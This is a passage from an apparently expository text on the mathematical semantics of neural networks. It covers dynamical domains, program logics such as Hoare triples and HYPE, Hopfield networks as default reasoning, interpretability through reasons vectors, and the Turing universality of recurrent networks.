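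This convenience depends on the strong assumption that some measurement can tell exactly whether x is below 0.5. In the upper space, no finite stage settles that question when x is 0.5, which is closer to what happens when someone reads an instrument. Hornischer's construction allows observations to overlap, so we could use "below 0.51" and "above 0.49" instead. A state in the overlap then has several histories, and the construction works with the set of them.

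### What the theorems establish

Hornischer's representation theorem covers every system whose state space is a standard Borel probability space and whose rule is measurable. The usual spaces of real vectors meet the first condition with any probability distribution, and measurability is much weaker than continuity. Every such system is isomorphic, in the measure-theoretic sense, to the system modelled by some dynamical domain. Hornischer defines such an isomorphism as a one-to-one correspondence that preserves the rule and the probabilities. It may leave out some states, as long as the remaining states have total probability 1 and no orbit leaves them.

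It follows that every such system is, up to probability zero, a continuous rule on a compact space. The older Jewett–Krieger theorem has a stronger conclusion, but it applies only to rules that preserve the probabilities and are ergodic, meaning that the state space does not split into two parts of positive probability that the rule never moves states between. Training need not preserve probabilities, so the more general result matters for neural networks.

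The representation theorem holds only up to probability zero, so it suits statistical questions better than worst-case guarantees. If all starting states are equally likely, 0.5 has probability zero, and no other state of the memory unit ever reaches it, so an isomorphism may leave it out. This omission doesn't affect where the unit usually ends up, but a guarantee for every input must also cover improbable ones, because an attacker can choose them.

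For zero-dimensional compact systems, Hornischer obtains a correspondence that includes every state and preserves the topology. A space is zero-dimensional if every open set is a union of clopen sets. The interval [0, 1] does not qualify, because its only clopen subsets are the empty set and the whole interval. In the 2025 paper, Hornischer suggests that restricting a system to a closed and bounded set and deleting the points with rational coordinates loses little in practice and leaves a compact zero-dimensional space. This does not work for the memory unit. It would delete 0 and 1, where nearly every orbit ends, and the remaining space would not be compact, since irrational numbers can converge to a rational one. Splitting the boundary points, as the dynamical domain does, avoids both problems.

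The construction also respects maps between systems. A morphism from a system X with rule T to a system Y with rule S is a map φ that preserves probabilities and satisfies φ(T(x)) = S(φ(x)), so that each step in X matches a step in Y. It too may ignore a set of probability zero. Write Dom(X) for the dynamical domain of X, and Sys(E) for the system modelled by a domain E. Hornischer proves that Sys is left adjoint to Dom, which means that the morphisms from Sys(E) to X correspond one to one to the morphisms from E to Dom(X). A question about maps between systems can thus become a question about maps between domains.

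The adjunction becomes an equivalence when restricted to a suitable class of topological systems and a corresponding class of dynamical domains, so two systems in that class are isomorphic exactly when their domains are. Moving from this class back to the wider, measure-theoretic one is a localization, which treats certain maps between topological systems as invertible.

The 2025 paper proves another equivalence, for systems that may have several next states or none. The state space must be compact, zero-dimensional and generated by countably many open sets. The rule takes each state to a closed set of possible next states, and it must be upper-hemicontinuous, meaning that a small change of state cannot add distant next states. At least one transition must exist. The domain consists of all closed sets of states ordered by reverse inclusion, which is Edalat's upper space with the empty set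 added at the top. The whole space, at the bottom, means that any state could come next, and the empty set means that no next state exists.

Hornischer calls the structures on the other side of the equivalence dynamic algebraic lattices. Each is a pair (L, α), where L is an algebraic lattice, meaning an algebraic domain in which any finite set of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. L must have countably many finite elements, and they must form a Boolean algebra. In our case they are the clopen sets. The map α from L to itself is Scott-continuous, and its value at any element is the greatest lower bound of its values at the co-atoms above that element. Co-atoms are the elements directly below the top, which here are the single states. The values of α at single states therefore completely determine its values at sets of states.

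A morphism from (L, α) to (M, β) links a coarser system to a finer one. It consists of a map ε from L to M and a map π back, each of which meets the same two conditions as α. In addition, π takes co-atoms to co-atoms, π∘ε is the identity, ε∘π lies below the identity, and

π∘β∘ε ≤ α and α∘π ≤ π∘β,

where "≤" means "gives at most as much information as". Take the four-cell system as the coarser one and the memory unit, with its split boundaries, as the finer one. Then π replaces each state by its cell, and ε expands each cell into all its states. If we replace 0.3 by its cell B and then take a step, we get "A or B". If we take the step first, we reach 0.1 and get A. The second route gives more information, as the second inequality allows. For the first inequality, expand B into its states, take a step and return to cells. We get "A or B", which is exactly what the four-cell rule gives.

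These conditions are weaker than bisimulation, which would require every state in B to be able to follow both of B's transitions. That requirement fails here because the state 0.3 can only go to A. A coarse system of this kind therefore includes every transition of the finer system, but it may also allow orbits that the finer system does not have.

### Is a network a limit of symbolic machines?

Each finite stage of the construction is a list of histories with a table of possible successors, which a program could store and manipulate. Hornischer argues from this that sub-symbolic computation is the limit of symbolic computation. The limit is profinite, meaning that finite objects and the maps between them completely determine an infinite object.

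Symbolic dynamics represents the states of a dynamical system by infinite sequences of symbols. Hornischer argues that this does not yet give a symbolic model of the computation, because each sequence is infinite even though its entries are symbols. Each finite element of a dynamical domain, by contrast, fits into a finite table.

A theorem supports the thesis as a claim about approximation, but it covers every measurable system, including systems that no Turing machine can simulate. For example, a neuron's threshold could be a number whose binary digits encode which programs halt. Every finite stage would still exist, and some program could produce each stage's table, but no single program could produce all the tables in turn. The thesis therefore does not imply that a symbolic machine can do whatever a real-valued system can. Hornischer says that the thesis is mostly a qualitative study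 of computation's topological and order-theoretic structure, and that domain theorists understand well how to add computability requirements.

Size is a more practical obstacle. If we divide the range of each neuron into four cells, a network of a hundred neurons has 4¹⁰⁰ combinations of cells, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and the domain contains sets of histories built from them. These tables are too large to write down for a real network. The construction explains how the finite approximations relate to the network, but it is not a practical way to analyse one.

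Entropy is the standard measure of how fast the number of possible histories grows. With the four cells, n observations of the memory unit allow only 2n + 2 histories, and its entropy is zero. The rule that doubles a number and drops the whole part allows 2ⁿ histories with the two cells [0, 0.5) and [0.5, 1), so each step reveals another bit about the starting state. As an application of dynamical domains, Hornischer defines a domain-entropy alongside the two classical notions, metric and topological entropy.

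### Full abstraction without surrounding programs

Hornischer suggests that the equivalence between systems and domains can be regarded as a form of full abstraction. Two programs behave alike if swapping one for the other inside any larger program makes no observable difference. A dynamical system has no syntax and no larger program around it, so the equivalence uses isomorphism as the criterion instead.

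Isomorphism is sometimes too strict, because it separates systems that an observer cannot tell apart. Suppose we add to the memory unit a second neuron that follows the same rule but is not connected to the first. Anyone who reads only the first neuron will notice no difference. But the enlarged system can settle in any of four states instead of two, so the systems are not isomorphic and their domains differ. Under a full abstraction theorem for programs, a program would normally count as equivalent to a copy that does extra, invisible work.

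In another respect, isomorphism is too coarse. Replacing x by 1 − x turns the memory unit into itself with 0 and 1 exchanged. Up to isomorphism, the domain therefore does not determine which of the two stands for "yes", and this matters to the user. We could repair this by marking some states as outputs with fixed meanings, but the theorem does not cover that added structure.

An earlier part of Hornischer's thesis leaves a similar question open for discrete systems. Isomorphic discrete systems have isomorphic domains, but the thesis does not identify a notion of behaviour that matches "having the same domain". Hornischer asks whether bisimulation is related to it.

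For networks, we could also supply the missing surroundings, in the form of other networks that provide inputs and read outputs. Two feed-forward networks are then indistinguishable exactly when they compute the same function, so the function is a fully abstract denotation, almost by definition.

This changes if the surroundings may also train the network. Suppose one network multiplies its input by a weight w = 1, and another multiplies it first by u = 2 and then by v = 0.5. Both return their input unchanged. After one step of gradient descent on the input 1 with the target 0, using step size 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, w falls to 0.9 in the first network. In the second, u falls to 1.95 and v to 0.3, so that network now multiplies its input by 0.585, and the two no longer compute the same function. A fully abstract semantics for trainable networks would have to include how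 their weights respond to data.

### Does the meaning of a network come from its layers?

Denotational semantics normally has to be compositional as well. *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), a neural-network paper that uses domain theory to formalise fixed points, states that the denotation of an expression may depend on the denotations of its subexpressions, but not on the expression itself. The meaning of the loop P, for example, came from the meanings of its test and its body. In a feed-forward network, the obvious parts to compose are the layers.

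Hornischer's construction does preserve the composition of morphisms between complete systems, each with its own rule. It is a functor, so if one morphism leads from X to Y and another from Y to Z, the domain map for the combined morphism is the composite of the two domain maps. A layer that turns a hundred numbers into ten, however, is only one step inside a single system. To find the dynamical domain of a network, we have to observe the assembled network, and the construction gives no way to derive that domain from separate domains for the layers. For discrete systems, Hornischer leaves open how much further compositionality goes, for example whether the denotation of a product of two systems is the product of their denotations.

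Edalat's map can be applied layer by layer. If f and g are successive layers, the set of outputs for a set of inputs A is g(f(A)), so the set map of the whole network is exactly the composite of the set maps of its layers. But f(A) can have a very complicated shape, so methods for bounding trained networks usually replace it with something simpler, which can lose information. For example, if one layer copies a number x between 0 and 1 and the next subtracts the copy from the original, the output is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because it uses only the range of each number, without the fact that they are equal.

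Category theorists have built a semantics for training that starts from the layers. One example, which Hornischer names as an inspiration, is *Backprop as Functor* (2019) by Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras. It describes a layer as a "learner" with four components: a set of parameters, a function that computes the output, a function that updates the parameters given an input and a target, and a "request" function that computes a better input, which becomes the target for the previous layer.

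The network with u = 2 and v = 0.5 shows how two learners compose. On the input 1, the first layer passes 2 to the second, which outputs 1. The target is 0, so the second layer lowers v to 0.3. Its request function subtracts the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's input, 0.5, from that input, 2, to give a request of 1.5. This request becomes the first layer's target. The first layer's output was 2, so its error is 0.5, and it lowers u to 1.95. Gradient descent on the whole network makes the same updates. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras prove that this holds in general for a fixed step size and a suitable error function. Gradient descent is then a functor, so the learner for a composite network is the composite of the learners for its layers.

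Later work has widened the approach. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell et al., 2022) represents layers as parametric lenses, which pair a forward computation with a backward one, and includes optimisers such as Adam that keep a memory of past gradients. *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović et al., 2024) uses related tools to describe how architectures, including recurrent networks, are put together.

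These accounts are compositional, which dynamical domains have not been shown to be, but they lack most of what domains provide. A learner has no order of information and no finite approximations, and it describes only a single update. Composing layers does not determine whether the weights converge under repeated updates, because convergence is a property of orbits. A semantics that combined compositionality with the advantages of domains would have to compute the dynamical domain of a training process from its layers, even though each layer's targets depend on all the layers after it.

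## Can statements about a network be proved in a program logic?

A Hoare triple {φ}P{ψ} uses the program P only as something that takes states to later states. In *Semantics for Non-symbolic Computation*, Hornischer therefore replaces P by the rule T of a dynamical system. The triple {φ}T{ψ} means that whenever we observe property φ now, we observe property ψ at the next step. Properties are clopen sets of states. As for a program that always ends, the triple is true exactly when every state in φ lies in T⁻¹(ψ), the set of states that T takes into ψ:

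φ ⊆ T⁻¹(ψ).

A single step of a deterministic system always ends, so partial and total correctness are the same thing here.

### Triples for the memory unit

The memory unit maps x to 2x − 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. The four cells from the previous section are A = [0, 0.25), B = [0.25, 0.5), C = [0.5, 0.75) and D = [0.75, 1]. The unit maps C onto [0.5, 1), which lies within the union of C and D, so {C}T{C or D} is true. But {C}T{D} is false, because 0.6 is in C and moves to 0.7, which is still in C.

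The inverse image of D gives the precondition that would have worked. Since 2x − 0.5 is at least 0.75 exactly when x is at least 0.625, T⁻¹(D) = [0.625, 1]. By the definition of a triple, every φ that guarantees D at the next step lies inside this set, so the set is the weakest precondition of D, the least we need to know about the present state to guarantee D.

This set cuts the cell C in half, so we cannot express it by referring only to the four cells. We need a collection of properties that contains T⁻¹(ψ) whenever it contains ψ. For the memory unit, repeatedly halving the cells is enough, because if a is an endpoint obtained this way, then so is the solution of 2x − 0.5 = a.

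Triples can be chained. If {φ}T{χ} and {χ}T{ψ} are true, then

φ ⊆ T⁻¹(χ) ⊆ T⁻¹(T⁻¹(ψ)),

so every state in φ is in ψ two steps later. The second inclusion holds because a state that moves into χ also moves into any set that contains χ. For the memory unit, this shows that every state from 0.5625 upwards is in D after two steps, and in general the weakest precondition for being in D after n steps is x ≥ 0.5 + 0.25/2ⁿ. If φ, χ and ψ are the same set, that set is an invariant. "C or D" is one, so a unit that starts at 0.5 or above stays there.

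"The unit will be in D at some time" is harder to express. It is true of exactly the states above 0.5. This set is not closed, because it contains states arbitrarily close to 0.5 but not 0.5 itself, which never reaches D. The property is therefore not clopen, even though "in D after n steps" is clopen for every n. Temporal logics, covered in a later section, have operators for such statements.

Triples can also describe training. In the toy model with one weight w, each update moves w halfway towards the number in the batch. The triple "if w is at least 0.5 and the next batch contains 1, then w is at least 0.75 after the update" is true. It would be false without the condition on the batch, because a batch containing 0 moves w from 0.5 to 0.25. Hornischer's own example of an observation is that a network with its current weights classifies a given image correctly. A triple could express that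 this is still true after the next update.

### "Next" as a logical operator

Let □ψ, read "next ψ", stand for T⁻¹(ψ), the set of states that T sends into ψ. If T is continuous, □ takes clopen sets to clopen sets. It also commutes with "and", "or" and "not". The clopen sets therefore form a Boolean algebra with an extra operator, and the triple {φ}T{ψ} can be written as the proposition "not φ, or next ψ", which is valid if it holds at every state.

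If a state can have several next states, □ψ has to mean that all of them lie in ψ, and □ no longer commutes with "or". In the four-cell system, for example, the state B is certain to move to "A or B" but is not certain to move to either one. □ψ may also fail to be clopen. Suppose the memory unit has a fault, so that from exactly 1 it may stay at 1 or drop to 0. The states certain to be in D at the next step are then those from 0.625 up to but not including 1, and this set is not closed. The fault is compatible with upper-hemicontinuity, the condition that Hornischer's 2025 paper imposes on rules. The paper notes that the standard coalgebraic treatment of such systems, which describes a system by its map from states to sets of next states, also needs lower-hemicontinuity. Roughly, this means that a small change of state cannot make a possible next state disappear, and it rules out the fault.

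For deterministic systems, Stone duality lets us recover the system from the algebra and □. Each state is again a consistent set of yes-or-no answers, and ψ holds at the next state exactly when □ψ holds at the present one. Since □ψ is the largest φ for which {φ}T{ψ} is true, the true triples determine □. Two deterministic systems with the same algebra and the same true triples are therefore isomorphic.

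Duality also gives a complete set of laws. Every Boolean algebra with an operator □ that commutes with "and", "or" and "not" comes from some system of this kind, so an equation that does not follow from the Boolean laws and these three laws for □ fails in some deterministic system.

Hornischer suggests that this duality can be seen as a form of partial correctness, but it provides less than Hoare's rules do. Hoare's axiom for assignments turns a line of program text directly into a precondition. Duality guarantees that the set T⁻¹(ψ) exists and has the right logical properties, but proving a triple about a particular image classifier still requires computing T⁻¹(ψ), or at least showing that φ lies inside it. Hornischer's proposal defines the triples but does not work through a network.

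### The trouble with intervals

The proposal assumes that the state space is compact and zero-dimensional. This excludes an interval of activations, whose only clopen subsets are the empty set and the interval itself. If a clopen subset of [0, 1] contains 0, then because it is closed, there is a largest t for which it contains all of [0, t]. If t were below 1, the subset would also contain the numbers just above t, because it is open, and t would not be the largest. So t is 1, and the subset is the whole interval. A logic restricted to clopen subsets of an interval could therefore express only trivial triples. The cells A to D become clopen only after we split the boundary points, as the dynamical domain does.

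For differential analysers, machines that solve differential equations, Hornischer proposes the simpler repair of deleting the countably many rational vectors. This fails for the memory unit and in general, because deleting countably many points from a square or a cube never leaves a compact space. A compact subset of a square or a cube is closed, so the deleted points would form an open set, but every nonempty open set there is uncountable.

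In two or more dimensions, the remaining space is not zero-dimensional either. For any two remaining points p and q in a square, uncountably many paths run straight from p to a point on the perpendicular bisector of the segment pq and then straight to q. These paths meet only at p and q, so each deleted point blocks at most one of them, and some path is left open. The remaining space is therefore still connected, and its only clopen sets are the empty set and the whole space.

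Deleting every vector with at least one rational coordinate would make the space zero-dimensional and remove only a set of volume zero. However, the remaining space would still not be compact, and the deletion would remove many of the states that matter. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with 0, which is rational, so every state with at least one inactive ReLU neuron would be deleted.

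We can repair this by starting from the properties instead of the points. We choose some cells, add all their inverse images under one step, two steps and so on, and close the collection under "and", "or" and "not". This gives a countable Boolean algebra with a "next" operator, and by Stone duality it is the algebra of clopen sets of a compact, zero-dimensional system. Each triple compares two members of the algebra, so it has the same truth value in the new system as in the original one. The triples therefore still work for real-valued states, and T doesn't need to be continuous. Reading the properties as observations remains doubtful, as it was for the dynamical domain.

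Another option is to ignore sets of probability zero. The Jewett–Krieger theorem and Hornischer's representation theorem both provide zero-dimensional counterparts in this sense. But chaining can fail if we also weaken the triples, so that {φ}T{ψ} allows exceptions of probability zero. In the memory unit, every state in A moves to 0, so {A}T{x = 0} is true. If all starting states are equally likely, the state 0 has probability zero, so the weakened triple {x = 0}T{x = 1} is also true. Chaining the two would prove that every state in A, apart from exceptions of probability zero, is at 1 after two steps, but all of them are at 0. Chaining cannot fail this way if the rule preserves probabilities, as the Jewett–Krieger theorem assumes, but the memory unit's rule does not preserve them.

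The topological problem disappears on a digital computer because finite precision leaves finitely many states, so every set of states is clopen and every rule is continuous. However, the topology no longer reflects which states are close to each other. The sets are also enormous, since a hundred neurons with 32 bits each have 2³²⁰⁰ combinations of values. One advantage for a safety guarantee is that the triples now account for rounding errors.

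### A logic of whole runs

A triple covers one step or a fixed number of steps. An earlier logic, proposed in Hornischer's *Toward a Logic for Neural Networks* (2019), describes entire runs. It counts two runs as the same behaviour if they merge after passing through the same cycles and stable states, on the grounds that these carry the information the network has computed. It orders behaviours by whether the system can extend one into another.

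The logic is HYPE, which the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb developed for other purposes. In HYPE, a statement at a point may be true, false, both or neither. Leitgeb proved that HYPE is decidable and has a sound and complete proof system.

Suppose a system starts in a state s and moves either to a or to b, where it stays. We mark a with the statement p and b with "not p". Neither statement is true yet at the run that consists only of s. Hornischer pairs each finite run with a partner, a second element that represents the long-run behaviours still open to it. The partner of the run s makes both p and "not p" true, since the system can still reach either state. A negation "not φ" is true at a run if φ is not true at its partner. So "not p" isn't true at s, because p might still come about.

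Hornischer proves that these runs and partners form a model of HYPE if the marking of states meets two conditions. First, no state may be reachable both from a state marked p and from one marked "not p". Second, if a run has not yet decided p, the system must be able to extend it to decide p either way.

Together these conditions are very restrictive for a deterministic network, because every run has only one continuation. If a run were undecided, the second condition would require that continuation to settle p both ways. Some later state would then be reachable from both kinds of marked state, which the first condition forbids. Every nonempty run must therefore be decided from the start. If we mark the memory unit's cell D with p and A with "not p", the run from 0.6 is undecided but can only go to D, so the theorem does not apply. The logic is better suited to training, where the choice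 of batches may leave more than one outcome open.

When the conditions hold, everything provable in HYPE is true of the system. Hornischer leaves open whether every law that these systems obey is provable in HYPE. The user chooses the marking beforehand, but the system then determines whether a compound statement is true at a given run.

### Conditionals with exceptions

Adding information to the precondition of a true triple never makes the triple false. If {φ}T{ψ} is true, so is {φ and χ}T{ψ}. Many everyday conditionals lack this property. We may accept that if it is a weekday, the shop is open, even though the shop closes on weekdays that are public holidays. A logic is nonmonotonic if further information can cancel a conclusion. Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors, and later Leitgeb, interpreted the activity of neural networks as nonmonotonic inference.

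A Hopfield network shows how this works. It is a recurrent network in which the connection between two neurons has the same weight in both directions. Let three neurons stand for "weekday", "holiday" and "open", with the value 1 for true and −1 for false. Give the connection between "weekday" and "open" the weight 1, and the connection between "holiday" and "open" the weight −2. The energy of a state is the sum, over all connections, of minus the weight times the product of the two neurons' values:

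E = −(weekday × open) + 2(holiday × open).

If we fix "weekday" at 1, the lowest-energy state has "open" at 1 and "holiday" at −1, with an energy of −3. If we also fix "holiday" at 1, the lowest-energy state has "open" at −1, with an energy of −1. So "weekday" alone implies "open", and "weekday and holiday" implies "not open".

Every Hopfield network of this kind corresponds exactly to a set of weighted defaults. A positive weight represents the default that two neurons agree, a negative weight represents the default that they disagree, and the size of the weight is the default's strength. Breaking a default raises the energy by twice its strength, so the lowest-energy state is the one whose broken defaults have the smallest total strength.

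A Hopfield network updates one neuron at a time and never increases its energy, so it can get stuck before reaching its lowest-energy state. Suppose "weekday" is fixed at 1 and the network starts with "holiday" at 1 and "open" at −1. Changing either neuron alone would raise the energy, so the network stays there with energy −1, although the minimum is −3. The conditional "if it is a weekday, the shop is open" is true of the lowest-energy state but not of this run. For the conditional to describe the network's behaviour, we also have to specify where the run starts. We choose the neurons' names in advance, but the conditionals follow from the weights.

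### When does a network encode a theory?

The Hopfield example relied on reading one neuron as "weekday" and another as "open". Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, give a general definition of such readings. An encoding function assigns to each state of a network a set of interpretations, which are ways of making the sentences of a logical language true or false. They apply this function to the states that the network approaches or keeps returning to in the long run, and combine the resulting sets by union or intersection. If the combined set is nonempty and every interpretation in it makes a theory true, the network is a neural model of that theory. If these interpretations also determine everything that follows from the theory, the network is a semantic encoding of it.

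One of their examples is a network that never settles. It has two neurons, A and B, each of which outputs 1 if its total input is at least 0, and otherwise 0. Each has a bias of 2, a connection to itself with weight −1 and a connection to the other with weight −1.5. If both neurons are at 0, each receives 2, so both move to 1. Each then receives 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so both return to 0. If only one neuron is at 1, both move to 1. In the long run the neurons always agree, so the network encodes "A if and only if B", although the truth values of A and B keep changing.

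The definition depends heavily on which encoding functions we allow. Without restrictions, any network with a single stable state encodes any consistent theory, because we can assign all the theory's models to that state. For example, after training has changed the memory unit's rule to 0.5x + 0.25, its only stable state is 0.5, which could stand for the axioms of arithmetic. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to Putnam's argument about rocks and programs and conclude that an encoding function should preserve some structure, though they leave open which structure.

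The usual restriction assigns one neuron to each atomic sentence. This rules out the trick but also excludes much of first-order logic, since a finite network cannot have a neuron for each of infinitely many sentences. A weaker restriction lets some neurons determine which objects a sentence is about, while others give its truth value. For example, two binary neurons can select one of four objects, and two more can show whether each of two predicates is true of it. These four neurons can cover eight atomic sentences, one object at a time.

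Many networks satisfy a theory only approximately. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore define measures of fidelity, which equal 1 exactly when the network is a neural model of the theory. One measure is the probability that the network's state satisfies the theory. As an example, they report a fidelity of 0.37 for a random network with two outputs and the theory that exactly one output is 1. However, both outputs are 1 with probability 0.16 and both are 0 with probability 0.21, so 0.37 is the probability that the network violates the theory. The fidelity should be 0.63.

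Odense and d'Avila Garcez also show that ordinary training fits the definition. The training labels form a theory with one sentence per example, and accuracy measures the network's fidelity to it. But high accuracy doesn't ensure that the network uses the intended concepts, and they point to work on "reasoning shortcuts", in which accurate networks have internal concepts with unintended meanings. A proof that a network encodes a theory is therefore about the network's long-run states under a given reading of its neurons, and doesn't establish that the reading is right.

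### Neurons as reasons

For trained networks, the main difficulty is usually finding a suitable reading. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) offer a way to measure how well a proposition fits a neuron. The user chooses a finite set of "worlds", such as images paired with their correct labels. A proposition is a set of worlds, such as all those where the label is 3. A neuron's reasons vector lists its activation in each world.

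To interpret the vector, we treat the neuron as evidence. Starting from some probability for each world, we multiply it by e raised to the neuron's activation there, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition is

½ log (odds after the update / odds before the update).

In an example with four equally likely worlds, two show a 3. If a neuron has activation 2 on those two and 0 on the others, the odds of a 3 rise from 1 to e², and the strength is 1. A negative strength means the neuron counts against the proposition. The same neuron can support several propositions, which is consistent with the common finding that single neurons are involved in several concepts.

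Hornischer and Leitgeb first tested the method on LeNet, a small image classifier, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. They used 1,024 images as worlds. Strengths were low in the early layers and higher in the later ones, and each output neuron strongly supported its own digit. They then changed activations in a hidden layer of 128 neurons to see whether the strengths predicted the effect. For images of a given digit, they pushed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit in the opposite direction. The prediction changed every time, except for the digit 1, but a large change to any 20 neurons might change the prediction. In a harder test, they tried to make the network output a particular digit for images of other digits by altering the 20 neurons that most strongly supported it. This worked in about 60% of cases for most digits, except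 3, 4 and 9.

They also trained a LeNet model to have stronger reasons by adding a loss term that rewards each output neuron for supporting its own digit. Its accuracy was 99.12%, against 99.11% for a comparison model, and the success rate in the harder test rose to between 60% and 80% for all digits. It also withstood adversarial noise better. Under the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, its accuracy was 78.6% against the comparison model's 69.9% at one noise level, and 44.6% against 27.1% at a higher one.

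A second version of the loss raised the success rate in the harder test well above 90% for every digit except 2, but did not make the model more robust. Better reasons, as measured by the intervention test, therefore do not by themselves explain the improved robustness. Hornischer and Leitgeb did not aim to propose a new defence, and they say further work should try more attacks and compare the results with known defences.

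Another experiment concerned fairness in predicting from Alabama census data whether a person earns more than a given threshold. The added loss term penalised differences between men and women in how strongly the output neuron supported a positive prediction. With a threshold of $25,000, this difference shrank without hurting performance. With $50,000, both models had a perfect score on this measure, but the newly trained one did better on disparate impact, a standard fairness metric.

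The method also works on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.2% accuracy. Hornischer and Leitgeb changed ten activations in its last layer: the five that most strongly supported the sentiment the model had chosen and the five that most strongly opposed it. This reversed 97.9% of the correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of the correct "negative" ones. They say that bigger models and harder tasks remain to be tested.

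These results are evidence that the chosen propositions describe something the network uses, but they are not proofs about its behaviour. A strength computed from 1,024 images is exact for those images but guarantees nothing about others, whereas a true triple {φ}T{ψ} covers every state in φ, including those that nobody has sampled. Reasons vectors could still help with proofs. Someone has to choose φ and ψ before proving a triple, and for the hidden layers of a trained network there is no obvious choice. Reasons vectors could suggest candidates, such as a set of activations that reliably accompanies the digit 3, and a proof could then establish whether every state in that set leads to the output "3".

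## Can a network imitate any program, and is there a universal one?

We rarely know what the neurons of a trained network represent, which makes it hard to know what to prove about them. We can avoid this problem by starting from a program and choosing the weights so that the network runs it. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, showed that this is possible for every program that a Turing machine can run.

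Their neurons work like the memory unit, except that each can take a weighted sum of several previous activations before adding a constant and cutting off the result at 0 and 1. All weights and activations are rational numbers. The number of neurons is fixed in advance, but a program may need any amount of memory, so the network has to store that memory in the digits of the activations.

### A stack in one activation

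A stack is a list of bits that a program can change only at the top, by pushing a new bit or popping the top one. The network stores a stack as one number q between 0 and 1. A bit b at depth i, counting from 1 at the top, adds (2b + 1)/4ⁱ to q, and an empty stack has q = 0. For example, the stack with 1 on top of 0 has q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125.

Every stack operation is now a formula that a neuron can compute:

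| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 0.8125 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | 4q − 2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1.25, cut off to 1 |
| Test whether the stack holds anything | 4q, cut off at 0 and 1 | 3.25, cut off to 1 |
| Pop the top bit b | 4q − 2b − 1 | 0.25, the stack 0 |
| Push a 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 0.953125, the stack 1, 1, 0 |

The base-4 code leaves a gap between stacks with a 0 on top, whose values lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and stacks with a 1 on top, whose values lie between 3/4 and 1. A neuron's response can rise from 0 to 1 within that gap. Ordinary binary digits would not work because the stack 1 would have the value 0.5 and the stack 0, 1, 1, …, 1 would have a value just below it, so a neuron would need an arbitrarily steep response to tell the two top bits apart.

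A program pops a stack at some steps and leaves it alone at others. The obvious way to switch between the two is to multiply by a control signal c. Jordan Pollack had already described a universal network that multiplies activations, and conjectured that the multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag manage with sums alone, by using negative inputs to hold a neuron at 0. If σ stands for the cut-off at 0 and 1, and b is the top bit, the new value of the stack is

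σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c).

When c is 1, the first term is 4q − 2b − 1, which pops the stack, and the second term is 0 because q is below 1. When c is 0, the first term is 0 and the second is q. For the stack 0.8125, the formula gives 0.25 if c = 1 and 0.8125 if c = 0.

### From two stacks to a Turing machine

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a finite table determines its next step. A network can represent the tape as two stacks, split at the machine's position. One stack holds the symbols to the left, with the nearest on top, and the other holds the current symbol and everything to its right. To move right, the network pops a symbol from the right-hand stack and pushes it onto the left-hand one. A single stack would not be enough, because the machine would have to discard the upper symbols to reach a deeper one.

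The rest of the machine is its table, or finite control. The network has one neuron for each control state. The neuron for the current state is at 1 and the others are at 0. The next control state and stack operations depend only on the current control state and what the network reads at the top of each stack, so a fixed set of neurons that act as logic gates can compute them. The network takes four steps for each step of the machine, plus a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. If the machine halts, a designated neuron changes from 0 to 1.

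The program P, which subtracts 2 from n while n is greater than 1, needs only one stack. We can represent n by a stack of n ones, which has the value q = 1 − 1/4ⁿ. Popping two ones turns q into 16q − 15, and c = σ(16q − 14) is 1 when n is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. One pass of the loop is therefore

q → σ(16q − 15) + σ(q − c).

Starting from n = 5, q takes the values 0.9990234375, 0.984375 and 0.75, which are the codes for 5, 3 and 1, and then stays at 0.75. The earlier proof that P turns every odd number into 1 also applies to this small neural network, because we know what each activation stands for.

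A universal Turing machine takes the description of another machine as part of its input and runs it. A network that simulates a universal machine can run any program without changing its weights. Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that 1,058 neurons are enough. Their first construction, in *Turing computability with neural nets* (1991), used just under 100,000 neurons and a code that made it exponentially slow. A later version used only 886 neurons and simulated machines in real time, with one network step for each machine step.

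The result depends on how the neurons respond. With hard thresholds, every activation is 0 or 1, so a network has finitely many states and can do no more than a finite automaton. Smooth responses are harder to handle than the cut-off because they never output exactly 1, but Kilian and Siegelmann (1996) proved in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* that networks with a common smooth response are also universal if there is no noise. If the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, a network can even compute functions that no Turing machine can.

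### The price in digits

The formula for popping multiplies q by 4, so any error in q is 4ᵏ times as large after k pops. A stack of k bits needs 2k binary digits. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps 53, so it can store any stack of up to 26 bits exactly. Beyond that, rounding can introduce an error of 2⁻⁵⁴, which after 27 pops would be as large as the whole range from 0 to 1.

A laptop also has finite memory, so it isn't strictly a Turing machine either. But we can add memory to a laptop without making its existing parts more accurate, whereas each extra bit on the network's stack requires an activation that is four times as accurate. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that a real network of 886 neurons could run arbitrary programs, and no reason to expect that training would find these weights. It does show that questions about programs, such as whether they halt,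 also arise for idealised networks. The next section covers these questions.

### Keeping data, operations and control apart

In a written program, we can point to the data, the operations on it, and the control that chooses the next operation. In *A modular architecture for transparent computation in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carmantini, beim Graben and colleagues (2016) construct networks that keep these three in separate groups of neurons.

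They write the tape with a dot at the machine's position, such as …01.10…. The symbols to the right of the dot become the digits of one number, and the symbols to its left, starting with the nearest, become the digits of another. A configuration of the machine is then a point in a square. Suppose a machine flips the bit to the right of the dot and then moves the dot one place to the right. If x stands for the left side and y for the right side, both in binary, the rule is

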